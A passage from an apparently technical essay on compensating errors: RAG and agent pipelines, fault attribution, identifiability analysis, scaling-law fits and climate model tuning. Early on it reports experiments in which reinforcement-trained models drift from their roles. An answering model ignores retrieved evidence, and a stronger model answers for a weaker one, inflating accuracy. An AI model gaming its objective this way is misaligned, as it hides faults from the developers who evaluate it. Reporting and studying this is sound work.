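*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a late component can learn to work around an early one. It describes a system that answers yes-or-no questions. One small language model writes a search query, a frozen keyword search fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a second small language model is instructed to answer from that passage. The researchers trained both language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

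The search sometimes fetched a wrong passage, so answering from memory was often safer. To test whether the model still used the passage, the researchers replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For a question about whether two Californian mountains are in the same state, for example, the new passage put one of them in Nevada. The model's answers agreed with such passages 86% of the time before the training and 54% afterwards, close to the 50.6% expected from a model that ignores the passage. Accuracy on the original questions had risen, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown only an improvement. The search was as unreliable as before, and improving it would probably have helped the model less after the training than before it.

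Compensation can also run in the other direction. In another system, a model with 7 billion parameters split a question into simpler ones for a much weaker model to answer. Training raised the share of these simpler questions that contained the answer from 14% to 60%. Cao and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty that keeps the effect of the model's role instructions close to its value before training. They measured this effect by how much the instructions change the probability of each next word, compared with neutral instructions. The penalty removed 86% of the gain in accuracy, on average over three runs, so most of the apparent progress had come from the stronger model answering for the weaker one.

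These results come from small models on two datasets, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current products. There are also limits to what a late component can make up for. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) examines ways of rewriting passages before a model answers from them. When the rewriting lost evidence, accuracy fell much less than the amount of evidence did, because models could answer some questions from their training or from other passages. But *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) reports that more reasoning by the answering model could not make up for poor search.

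### Fault attribution in language-model agents

Finding the component or step that caused a failure, known as fault attribution, is difficult even for people. For the benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts labelled failures in multi-agent systems. Agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models also do poorly when developers simply ask them to find the mistake, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

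Several recent methods therefore replace steps to locate the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with a suggested correction and reruns all the later steps. It counts the step as responsible if at least one correction makes the run succeed. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can do this.

Both methods start from failed runs, so they would miss a fault that a later component has offset. A replacement can also make a run succeed without correcting the original error. If a new first step contains the final answer, as the simpler questions did in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the run may succeed no matter which later step was at fault.

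Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, tested whether the component most to blame is also the best one to repair. Their agent handles simulated customer requests to an online shop. It rewrites the request, plans a response, chooses a software tool and writes a reply, with a separate language-model call for each. On 500 tasks, they replaced each module's output with one from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran the later modules again. A judge model rated the severity $s_i$ of each module's errors, and the researchers combined the ratings into a failure index:

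$$F = -\sum_i \log(1-s_i)$$

An increase in $F$ means that the agent got worse. Replacing the output of the router, which chooses the tool, lowered $F$ by 1.018, more than replacing any other module's output did. Replacing the rewritten request lowered it by only 0.357. Yoon and Kim then added five examples of past mistakes and their corrections to one module's prompt and tested the agent on 111 other tasks.

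| Base model | Examples given to the router | Examples given to the request rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. Some runs show one module compensating for another's error. In one, a customer asked to cancel one order and change the address on a second. The planner labelled the request a modification, but the router still chose the cancellation tool.

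Yoon and Kim's other results fit their explanation badly. Feeding correct tool choices into the agent improved it more than anything else, lowering $F$ by 2.007 with GPT-4o-mini. If the reply writer had depended on the router's errors, correct choices should have made the agent worse. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference. The five examples may have been the problem, since all showed severe mistakes in choosing a tool and may have pushed the router towards wrong choices on other tasks. The measure of adaptation is also weak. It counts the tasks in which the router's new choice, made from corrected inputs, leads to a better result than its old one, and this could happen with a router that had no special adaptation. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that they need an independent measure.

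### Testing each component separately

A component test gives one part a known input and checks its output directly, so later parts can't compensate for its errors. A test of the scanner alone would have found the missing decimal points. Such tests are less common than overall scores. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which more than 66% of studies relied almost entirely on high-level accuracy or success rates. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends that developers of search-based systems test the search and the written answer separately as well as together.

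*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a suite of 238 tests for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Nearly all of them test a single part of the agent. The tests use only the parts that work without a language model, so the whole suite runs in about 2.4 seconds. The researchers broke seven parts, one at a time. For six of them, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the pass rate on the broken part's own tests fell by 25 to 91 points.

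These faults were hard to see in the overall score because each one affected only a small share of the cases, not because another component was compensating. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a component's own tests fail partly by design, since developers wrote them to check that component. The results of most other test groups barely changed, which is more informative because it makes the fault easy to locate. If a component has no tests, the suite reports it as uncovered instead of giving it a perfect score.

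Developers often don't have correct answers for intermediate outputs. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) addresses this for pipelines of image models, such as one that inspects railways. The method changes an image in a way that shouldn't matter, for instance by adding fog, and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. A case counts as a failure if any component fails its check, even if the final output is fine. A component's failure contribution is the share of these failures in which it failed its own check. This can reveal a fault that a later component offsets, but not one that is always the same, so a scanner that always drops the decimal point would pass.

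Checking only the format of intermediate outputs can be misleading. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) ran 60 cases based on consumer complaints through a decision stage, an audit stage and an escalation stage, using complete evidence and three kinds of damaged evidence. In all nine comparisons, the stage's success rate fell when the evidence was damaged, while the share of outputs in a valid format rose, though three of the increases could be due to chance. Among outputs in a valid format, the audit stage always detected the damage and the escalation stage never recovered from it. The success measure relied on the model's own judgement of validity, and Rahman tested only one model.

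Component tests can't replace tests of the whole system. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models better at predicting the next step when they were given a correct history. When the models had to build on their own earlier steps, they still failed nearly all the workflows that required tools.

### Does cancellation matter if the whole system works?

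There is a reasonable case for leaving compensating errors alone. The company with the faulty scanner still gets the correct payments it wants. Training components together can also produce a better system than perfecting each one separately, because each can adapt to the others' weaknesses. *Optimas* (2025) argues for optimising such systems as a whole, and trains a separate reward for each component that should rise when the overall result improves. In the search experiment by Cao and colleagues, the penalty meant to keep components to their roles reduced final accuracy from 44.7% to 38.0%. Nushi and colleagues advise against repairs that lower the current system's quality.

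The main objection is that the errors cancel only for the components and inputs used in the tuning. If a new supplier uses the same invoice format, the scanner will drop the decimal point and the payment model will have no rule to correct it, so the company will pay 100 times too much. An answering model that relies on memory will be wrong when the facts change, even if the search finds the new facts.

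Replacing a component is also risky. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines what happens when developers upgrade a model that grades search results but keep its prompt. An upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 made 4.8% of individual judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A later upgrade, from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, made only 2.3% of them worse with the first prompt. These figures show that developers should test again after an upgrade, but they don't prove that the old model and prompt had compensating errors, because two models will always disagree on some cases.

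Keeping components to their roles can also raise accuracy. When Cao and colleagues tried several strengths of the penalty on the search system, the weakest raised accuracy from 34% to 41% and agreement with the replaced passages from 75% to 90%. They suggest that a weak penalty can help when the model's memory is less reliable than the passages.

Whether cancellation is acceptable depends mostly on who controls the components. A single team that retrains and tests the whole system after every change can safely tolerate much of it. Wu and colleagues list reasons why retraining and testing the whole system is often impossible: another company may own some of the models, one early model may serve hundreds of later ones, and large models are too expensive to retrain often. In such systems, developers can keep the compensation but should record the early component's error rate and which later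 components correct for its errors. Whoever repairs the scanner will then know to retrain the payment model too.

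## Identifiability analysis: finding the errors a fit can hide

To test a component separately, developers need its outputs and the correct answers for them. When they have only the whole system's scores, they can still examine how each score depends on each part to work out which faults the scores could reveal. This is called identifiability analysis. A parameter is *identifiable* if the available measurements can determine its value.

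### Two explanations for one score

Suppose a system finds the right passage for a share $r$ of questions, answers a share $g$ of those questions correctly, and always fails without the passage. Its score is $S = rg$. A score of 0.72 could come from $r = 0.9$ and $g = 0.8$, or from $r = 0.8$ and $g = 0.9$. Developers considering improvements to the search need to know which, because perfect search would raise the score to 0.80 if $g$ is 0.8 and to 0.90 if $g$ is 0.9.

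More questions of the same kind won't help, because many pairs of values would produce the same score even if the developers knew it exactly. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect, unlimited data of the chosen kind would determine its value, and here neither $r$ nor $g$ is. The judge's pass rate had the same problem, since that one number depended on three unknowns. Measuring either rate separately would determine the other. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, $g$ must be $0.72/0.9 = 0.8$.

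*Practical identifiability* means that the data the developers actually have determine a parameter's value closely enough. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*. Suppose people check the search on 50 questions and see that it found the right passage for 45. The 95% interval for $r$ runs from about 79% to 96%, so $g$ could be anywhere from 75% to 92%, and both explanations remain possible. If they check 2,000 questions and see that the search found the right passage for 1,800, $g$ lies between 79% and 81%.

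The choice of measurements can matter more than their number. Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, use this curve as a test case:

$$h(t) = \theta_1 + \theta_2 t^2 + \theta_3\,[(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)+2]$$

At $t = 1$, 2 and 3 the bracket equals 2, so measurements at those points depend only on $\theta_2$ and the sum $\theta_1 + 2\theta_3$. No number of them would separate $\theta_1$ from $\theta_3$. One measurement at $t = 4$, where the bracket equals 8, would separate them if the other measurements were accurate. A large set of very similar test questions can likewise fail to separate parameters.

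### The sensitivity matrix

The analysis usually starts with the table of sensitivities $A$ from the absorption formula, which has a row for each score and a column for each parameter. To fill in each column, developers raise that parameter a little, recompute every score, and divide the changes by the size of the step.

The *rank* of the matrix is the number of independent combinations of parameters that affect the scores. If the rank is lower than the number of parameters, small changes in at least one combination have almost no effect on the scores. For $S = rg$ at $r = 0.9$ and $g = 0.8$, the matrix is $(0.8,\ 0.9)$ and its rank is 1. Raising $r$ by 0.009 and lowering $g$ by 0.008 gives $0.909 \times 0.792 = 0.71993$, almost the same as the original score of 0.72.

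Full rank is not enough, though. Suppose the developers add a second test in which they hand the system the correct passage for 5% of the questions. The new score is $S_2 = 0.05g + 0.95rg$, and the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.90 \\ 0.76 & 0.905 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank 2, so the two parameters are structurally identifiable. But its *singular values*, which measure how strongly independent combinations of the parameters affect the scores, are 1.69 and 0.024. The weaker combination has about a seventieth of the effect of the stronger one. Solving the two equations for the answering rate gives $g = 20S_2 - 19S$, so an error of one percentage point in either score shifts $g$ by about 20 points.

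If the model of the system is a formula, this analysis takes almost no computation. For a running AI system, it takes one evaluation for the starting point and one for each parameter, although developers can often recompute the effect of a threshold or mixing weight from logged outputs. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the effect of a small step can't be distinguished from sampling error. Using the same questions before and after the step usually reduces the standard error a lot.

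Singular values also depend on the parameters' units. Measuring a parameter in thousands instead of ones changes how strong its effect appears. A common solution is to take logarithms of positive parameters, so that the analysis compares percentage changes.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix combines the sensitivities with the sampling error of each score:

$$F = A^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}A$$

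where $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the scores on its diagonal if their errors are independent. The inverse of $F$ gives approximate variances for the estimated parameters. With 1,000 questions in each test, the standard error of $g$ in the example is 0.39, so the estimate is useless. If the developers supply the correct passage for every question in the second test instead, the standard error falls to 0.013. They would need about 950 times as many questions to get the same precision from the 5% version.

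If $F$ has no inverse, at least one combination of parameters leaves the scores unchanged to first order, and the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero give these combinations. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so analysts have to choose a cut-off for treating them as zero. Wang and Hao use values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ in different examples, and the choice can determine whether a parameter counts as identifiable. A further measurement can make more parameters identifiable. In Wang and Hao's epidemic model with three parameters, simulated counts of infectious people identified only two of them. Adding counts of people who had caught the disease but could not yet pass it on identified all three.

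The matrix describes only the neighbourhood of the fitted values, and it can mislead even there. Suppose developers pick the threshold $\tau$ with the highest accuracy, and accuracy near the peak is $0.80 - 2(\tau - 0.7)^2$. The slope at the peak is zero, so the Fisher information about the threshold is also zero. Yet a threshold of 0.8 would lower accuracy by two points, which a large test could detect. Wang and Hao (2026) analyse this kind of case in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*. They show that curvature can still constrain the parameter, but the parameter's error shrinks only with the square root of the error in the data. Halving the uncertainty in the threshold would therefore require a score four times as precise, and so 16 times as many questions. In a model of HIV infection, the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty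 was off by more than a factor of ten when curvature was ignored.

### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood doesn't rely on slopes. To profile $g$, developers fix it at some value, refit every other parameter, and record how well the best remaining fit matches the data. They then repeat this for other values of $g$. If all the measurements have the same known variance $\sigma^2$, the loss of fit is

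$$\Lambda(g) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\min_{\text{other parameters}} Q(g) - Q_{\min}\right]$$

where $Q$ is the sum of squared residuals and $Q_{\min}$ is its lowest value with every parameter free. The values of $g$ with $\Lambda$ below 3.84 form an approximate 95% interval.

If the score of 0.72 is the only data, the profile is flat from $g = 0.72$ to $g = 1$, since setting $r = 0.72/g$ reproduces the score. Below 0.72 the fit gets worse, because $r$ would have to exceed 1. The score therefore sets a lower limit on $g$, which the sensitivity matrix at the fitted point would not show. If the developers also measure $g$ directly and get 80% on 1,000 questions, the interval includes 0.82, where $\Lambda$ is 2.5, but not 0.83, where it is 5.6.

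Refitting is essential. If the developers moved $g$ and left $r$ alone, the score would change at once and $g$ would look well determined.

The refitting takes a lot of compute if every trial needs new output from a language model. Profiling one parameter at 20 values, with 50 trial settings for each refit, takes 1,000 evaluations, or a million answers if each evaluation has 1,000 questions. Profiling therefore makes most sense for models of the system and for settings that developers can test on logged outputs. It also depends on the optimiser finding the best fit at each point, which isn't guaranteed even for a formula with five parameters.

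### Sloppy directions in scaling laws

Modellers call a combination of parameters *sloppy* if it can change a great deal while the fit barely changes. Language-model scaling laws have this problem. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from its size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

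$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $D$ is the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and the other five symbols are the fitted parameters. ($A$ is a single number here, not the sensitivity matrix.)

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They fitted the formula first without the five runs that had the fewest tokens per parameter, and then with them. The last three rows of the table are losses calculated from the published values.

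| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-analysis, 240 runs | Re-analysis, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.635 | 2.633 | 2.632 |
| Loss at 10 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.160 | 2.175 | 2.188 |
| Loss at 1 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.809 | 1.886 | 1.940 |

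$B$ rises thirtyfold from left to right, yet the three formulas agree almost perfectly on the smallest model in the table. A larger $\beta$ makes $D^{\beta}$ larger, but over the range of $D$ in the data, a larger $B$ offsets most of this and $E$ makes up much of the rest. Far beyond that range, $B$ and $E$ no longer compensate for the change in $\beta$, so the predictions diverge.

This is acceptable for predictions within the range of the data, but it is a problem for anyone who treats $B$ or $E$ as a fact about language. With all 245 runs, the standard error of $B$ was 61,650, about five times the estimate.

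Even when a fit is sloppy, changing one parameter alone can make it much worse. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rounding raises the last term of the formula by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because no other parameter changed to compensate. The rounded formula fitted the reconstructed data much worse than the unrounded one.

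Some combinations of parameters are better determined than the individual parameters. The best model size for a given amount of computing grows as a power of that amount, with exponent $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Besiroglu and colleagues report an exponent of 0.513 without the five runs and 0.512 with them. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same table give 0.567 rather than 0.512, but even a change from 0.513 to 0.567 is modest compared with a sixfold rise in $B$.

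Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. An interval that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later traced the problem to an optimiser that stopped too early, both in the main fit and in the repeated fits used to produce the interval. The repeated fits agreed with one another because they hardly moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the same figure that the interval should be about 0.045 wide. It also reproduces the narrow interval by starting every repeated fit from the main fit's final values, which is a common shortcut. A narrow interval is therefore poor evidence of identifiability until somebody has checked the optimiser.

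In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied how far good fits can disagree. On four real sets of training runs, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

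Part of that disagreement came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation wouldn't remove all of it. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of 74.6. For this example, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a search that divides the parameter space into boxes and discards a box only after proving that it contains no good fit. This gives a range guaranteed to contain the predictions of every fit within the chosen tolerance. Computing each end of the range took under a minute for a formula with three parameters, but the method required too much computation for the five-parameter fits at the tolerances they needed. The 1% tolerance is not a confidence level, so the range doesn't show how likely each prediction is.

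Other papers disagree on how much this matters for choosing a model size, the main use of scaling laws. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice holds under a range of deliberate changes to their analysis. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports allocation exponents from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the fitting choices. In *Skaling* (2026), a related formula implies that larger training budgets need fewer tokens per parameter on one dataset and more on another. Sloppiness could explain this, but the datasets may also really differ. The advice to scale model size and data roughly equally looks much more reliable than any single fitted coefficient.

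### An identifiable parameter with the wrong value

All these methods take the frozen components as correct. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, show how badly this can go wrong. They simulated cells growing in a dish according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = ru\left[1 - \left(\frac{u}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where $u$ is the density of cells, $K$ is the highest density the dish can support, $r$ is the growth rate at low density, and $\beta$ controls how crowding slows growth. The true values were $r = 1$ per day and $\beta = 2$. They then fitted the standard logistic model, which fixes $\beta$ at 1.

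The fits were excellent, and the data determined $r$ precisely. But the estimate of $r$ depended strongly on the number of cells in the dish at the start. For starting densities of $K/10$ and $K/2$, the ranges of plausible values did not overlap, and neither contained the true rate. A biologist could easily have concluded that these were two different kinds of cell.

A little algebra explains the shift. To match the true growth at density $u$, the logistic model needs a rate of

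$$\frac{1-(u/K)^2}{1-u/K} = 1 + \frac{u}{K}$$

if its $K$ is correct. That is 1.1 at a tenth of capacity and 1.5 at half capacity. An experiment that starts at half capacity has no data from lower densities, so the fit has to settle on a higher rate. With only one starting density, as Browning and colleagues point out, the mistake would probably go unnoticed.

In a second simulation, more data made the problem worse. The cells also spread across the dish, but the researchers recorded only the average density. They compared the logistic model with a flexible one that estimates the shape of the crowding effect from the data. The true growth rate was again 1.

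| Model and starting pattern | 95% interval, 5 observations per time point | 95% interval, 200 observations per time point |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, wide gap in the cells | 0.648 to 0.699 | 0.689 to 0.697 |
| Logistic, narrow gap | 0.868 to 0.920 | 0.909 to 0.918 |
| Flexible, wide gap | 0.772 to 1.119 | 0.909 to 1.054 |
| Flexible, narrow gap | 0.750 to 1.165 | 0.952 to 1.112 |

Karami and colleagues propose an index of practical identifiability, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of an interval's upper limit to its lower limit. A value of 1 means a tenfold range, and smaller is better. The logistic model's interval of 0.689 to 0.697 has an index of about 0.005, which is very good, but the true value is far outside the interval. Karami and colleagues warn that a narrow interval need not contain the true value.

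Fixing the value of an unidentifiable parameter, the usual remedy, can cause this error. When researchers fit $r$, $K$ and $\beta$ together, a change in $r$ can be partly offset by a change in $\beta$, so the estimates become uncertain. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 removes the uncertainty without adding any information about $\beta$. In the first simulation, letting $\beta$ vary brought the true rate back inside the interval for both starting densities. The interval for the dish that started half full became about ten times as wide, which was appropriate because that experiment contained no data on growth at low density.

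Developers take the same risk when they reuse a judge's error rates for a new agent.

### Auditing the frozen components

An identifiability analysis therefore has to include the parts that the fit leaves alone. Developers can do this in five steps:

1. List the frozen components, including fixed settings, assumed numbers and the form of every formula.
2. Change one of them by a plausible amount without touching the fitted parameters, and record the change in each score. Divided by the size of the step, these changes form a column $b$.
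3. Measure the sensitivities $A$ of the scores to the fitted parameters in the same way.
4. Calculate the share of the effect that the fitted parameters can reproduce, $\lVert AA^{+}b\rVert^2/\lVert b\rVert^2$, and compare the remainder, $(I-AA^{+})b$ times the size of the plausible error, with the sampling error of the scores.
5. If the remainder is too small to detect, add a measurement that separates the two, or free the frozen component and report the wider interval.

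The remainder in step 4 is the visible residual from the earlier formula. Wang and Hao use an index of the same form to rank individual parameters by identifiability, and show that it approximates the profile likelihood with much less computation.

In the search example, the developers might fit only $g$. They have the ordinary score and the score with every correct passage supplied, each from 1,000 questions. They take $r = 0.9$ from an old test and assume that the grader never passes a wrong answer. If the grader actually passes a share $\ell$ of wrong answers, the two scores are $rg + \ell(1-rg)$ and $g + \ell(1-g)$. At the starting point $r = 0.9$, $g = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0$, the sensitivities of the two scores to $g$ are 0.9 and 1.

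| | Search rate $r$ | Grader's leniency $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the two scores, per unit | 0.80 and 0 | 0.28 and 0.20 |
| Share that $g$ can reproduce | 45% | 95% |
| Assumed value, and true value in the test | 0.9, really 0.8 | 0, really 0.1 |
| Residuals after fitting $g$ | about 4 points | about 0.5 points |
| Fitted $g$ (true value 0.80) | 0.76 | 0.825 |
| 95% margin for $g$ if this value is free too | ±0.025 | ±0.09 |

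Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. An error of 0.1 in the search rate leaves residuals about three times that size, so the developers would probably notice it. The same error in the grader's leniency leaves residuals of half a point, which nobody would notice. The developers would report $g$ as 0.825 ± 0.02, and the true value would be outside their interval.

Fitting the leniency as a free parameter widens the margin to 0.09, and the interval includes 0.80. It would be better to measure the leniency, which the developers could do by giving the grader 200 answers they know to be wrong and counting how many it passes. Adding this third score to the fit reduces the share of the leniency's effect that $g$ can reproduce from 95% to 10%.

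The main difficulty is choosing realistic changes. This is easy for an assumed number. For a frozen language model, developers might swap in another version, remove some of its input, or alter its outputs to imitate a suspected fault. Adding random noise is a poor substitute because the faults that a fit can hide best are often systematic. Changing each of ten frozen components once, and running two tests of 1,000 questions each after every change, takes up to 20,000 new answers, plus the starting run.

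The audit can also give false reassurance, because it covers only the components on the list and the kinds of change that the developers tried. Two faults may each leave visible residuals but cancel when they occur together, so developers should also check combinations of columns if they suspect several faults. For large changes, refitting the parameters is safer than trusting the slopes. In Browning and colleagues' example, the audit would reveal the problem only if $\beta$ were on the list. The auditor would then generate data with $\beta = 2$, fit the model with $\beta = 1$, and find that the fit was still excellent.

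### Discrepancy terms and prior knowledge

Often nobody knows which frozen part is wrong. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), offered a general solution, which is to add an unknown error function to the model:

$$z(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a measurement under conditions $x$, $\eta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ is random measurement error, and $\delta$, the *discrepancy term*, is the model's systematic error. They described $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, usually smooth ones. The fit then estimates $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, so $\theta$ no longer has to account for the whole gap between the model and reality.

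This creates a new identifiability problem. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) points out that for any value of $\theta$, some curve $\delta$ makes the model match reality perfectly. Within the range of the data, unlimited data would reveal the sum of the model and its error, but not how much each contributes. Predictions in that range are good, but the parameters and predictions far outside it remain uncertain.

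Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tested the method on the machine that loses work to friction. With a general-purpose discrepancy term, the interval for the estimated efficiency was much wider, and more data no longer made it falsely precise. The interval still missed the true value of 0.65. They recovered it only after adding realistic knowledge about friction, namely that the error and its slope are zero at zero effort and that the error becomes more negative as effort increases.

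*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) similarly concludes that, for calibration methods in general, an analyst who wants accurate parameters has to assume something about the form of the discrepancy. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that detailed knowledge of the discrepancy's slopes is hard to obtain, and tries rougher assumptions on the same machine. One is that the model's errors average zero over some range of efforts. With perfect data, this assumption gives an efficiency of 0.574 for efforts from 0.2 to 4, and 0.628 for efforts from 0.2 to 1. The second estimate is closer to the true value of 0.65 because friction matters less at low effort, and the analyst has to know this to choose the range.

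Residuals can't replace this knowledge. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the residuals after a fit form a smooth or correlated pattern. That is sensible when there is a pattern, but a fit that has absorbed the error leaves little or none. Measuring other outputs of the system is more useful. In *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in controlled simulations that additional outputs constrained the parameters in complementary ways. They also found that a better description of the measurement noise made the results less overconfident but did not necessarily bring the estimates closer to the truth.

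In the search example, the grader's leniency is a simple discrepancy term. Suppose the system scores 80% when it is given every correct passage. If the leniency has no known limit, the true answering rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. If earlier checks show that the grader passes at most 10% of wrong answers, the lower limit rises to 77.8% under the range formula for judges, ignoring sampling error.

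## Fitting the same parameters twice and comparing the results

Putting a limit on the grader's leniency worked because somebody already suspected the grader. Developers can also detect structural errors that nobody suspects by fitting the same parameters to two different datasets and comparing the fitted values. The test comes from climate modelling, where compensating errors are an old problem.

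### How climate modellers tune clouds

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 25 to 300 km wide. Many clouds are much smaller, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect. These formulas contain numbers that are hard or impossible to measure, and modellers adjust them until the simulated climate resembles the real one. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how they do it.

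The main target is the planet's energy balance. Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre from the Sun and sends almost all of it back to space. A change of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts a model's surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts, so a small change to the clouds is usually enough to correct the balance. For example, modellers might make ice crystals fall faster, which leaves less ice cloud, so the model absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat. In a 2014 poll, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to reach targets such as the energy balance.

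A climate model can match the total radiation balance with the wrong clouds, because their errors can cancel out. Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque, in *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, list cases from earlier work, including offsetting errors in low, middle and high clouds. They also traced one compensation to its cause. Until recently, most climate models ignored light that passes through the sides of clouds. Leaving it out makes clouds reflect too little sunlight when the sun is low. The researchers tuned a model's cloud parameters to match accurate sunlight figures at several sun angles. Without the sideways light, the model matched them reasonably well only if it produced too much cloud. When they matched the average over sun angles instead, the compensation disappeared. The experiment covers only one type of cloud in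 a simplified setting, but it shows that a more detailed target can force parameters to compensate if a component that is held fixed can't reproduce the detail.

Hourdin and colleagues consider some compensation unavoidable and even desirable, because a model with the wrong energy balance gets most other things wrong too. But when modellers later introduce a better cloud formula, the tuned model's scores often fall, as the invoice system's did when the scanner was repaired. The more heavily they have tuned the old version, the harder it is to show that the new formula is an improvement.

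### Matching past warming for different reasons

The best-known sign of compensation across whole climate models comes from Kiehl (2007), *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*. Forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the planet) and other influences. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Kiehl found that total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold.

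An approximation given by Hourdin and colleagues shows how this leads to the same past warming:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

Here $F$ is the forcing, $\kappa$ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat, and $\lambda$ is a negative number that is closer to zero in more sensitive models. The two models below are invented, but their values of $\lambda$ are within the range for real models, and both have $\kappa = 0.8$.

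| | More sensitive model | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Past forcing, watts per square metre | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Past warming | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming at a future forcing of 4 | 2.5 °C | 1.7 °C |

The past record can't distinguish the two models. Their predictions diverge once greenhouse gases dominate and the difference in aerosols no longer offsets the difference in sensitivity.

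The correlation doesn't prove that modellers deliberately tuned their models to past warming. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a weaker correlation of about −0.5 in the next generation of models and thought it unlikely to be chance, but noted that nobody can reconstruct every decision behind a model. Hourdin and colleagues add that other explanations exist and that the pattern was less clear in the following generation.

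Knutti also argues that the correlation is no cause for alarm. If past warming helped to select the models, it constrains their parameters, and constraints naturally produce correlations. In Knutti's simulations, a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by only about 20% and hardly changed the average. The case for human-caused warming rests on patterns in space and time, not on the models' match with past warming. This is a good defence of the projections, but it means agreement with past warming is no longer independent evidence that a model is right.

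### The two-fit test

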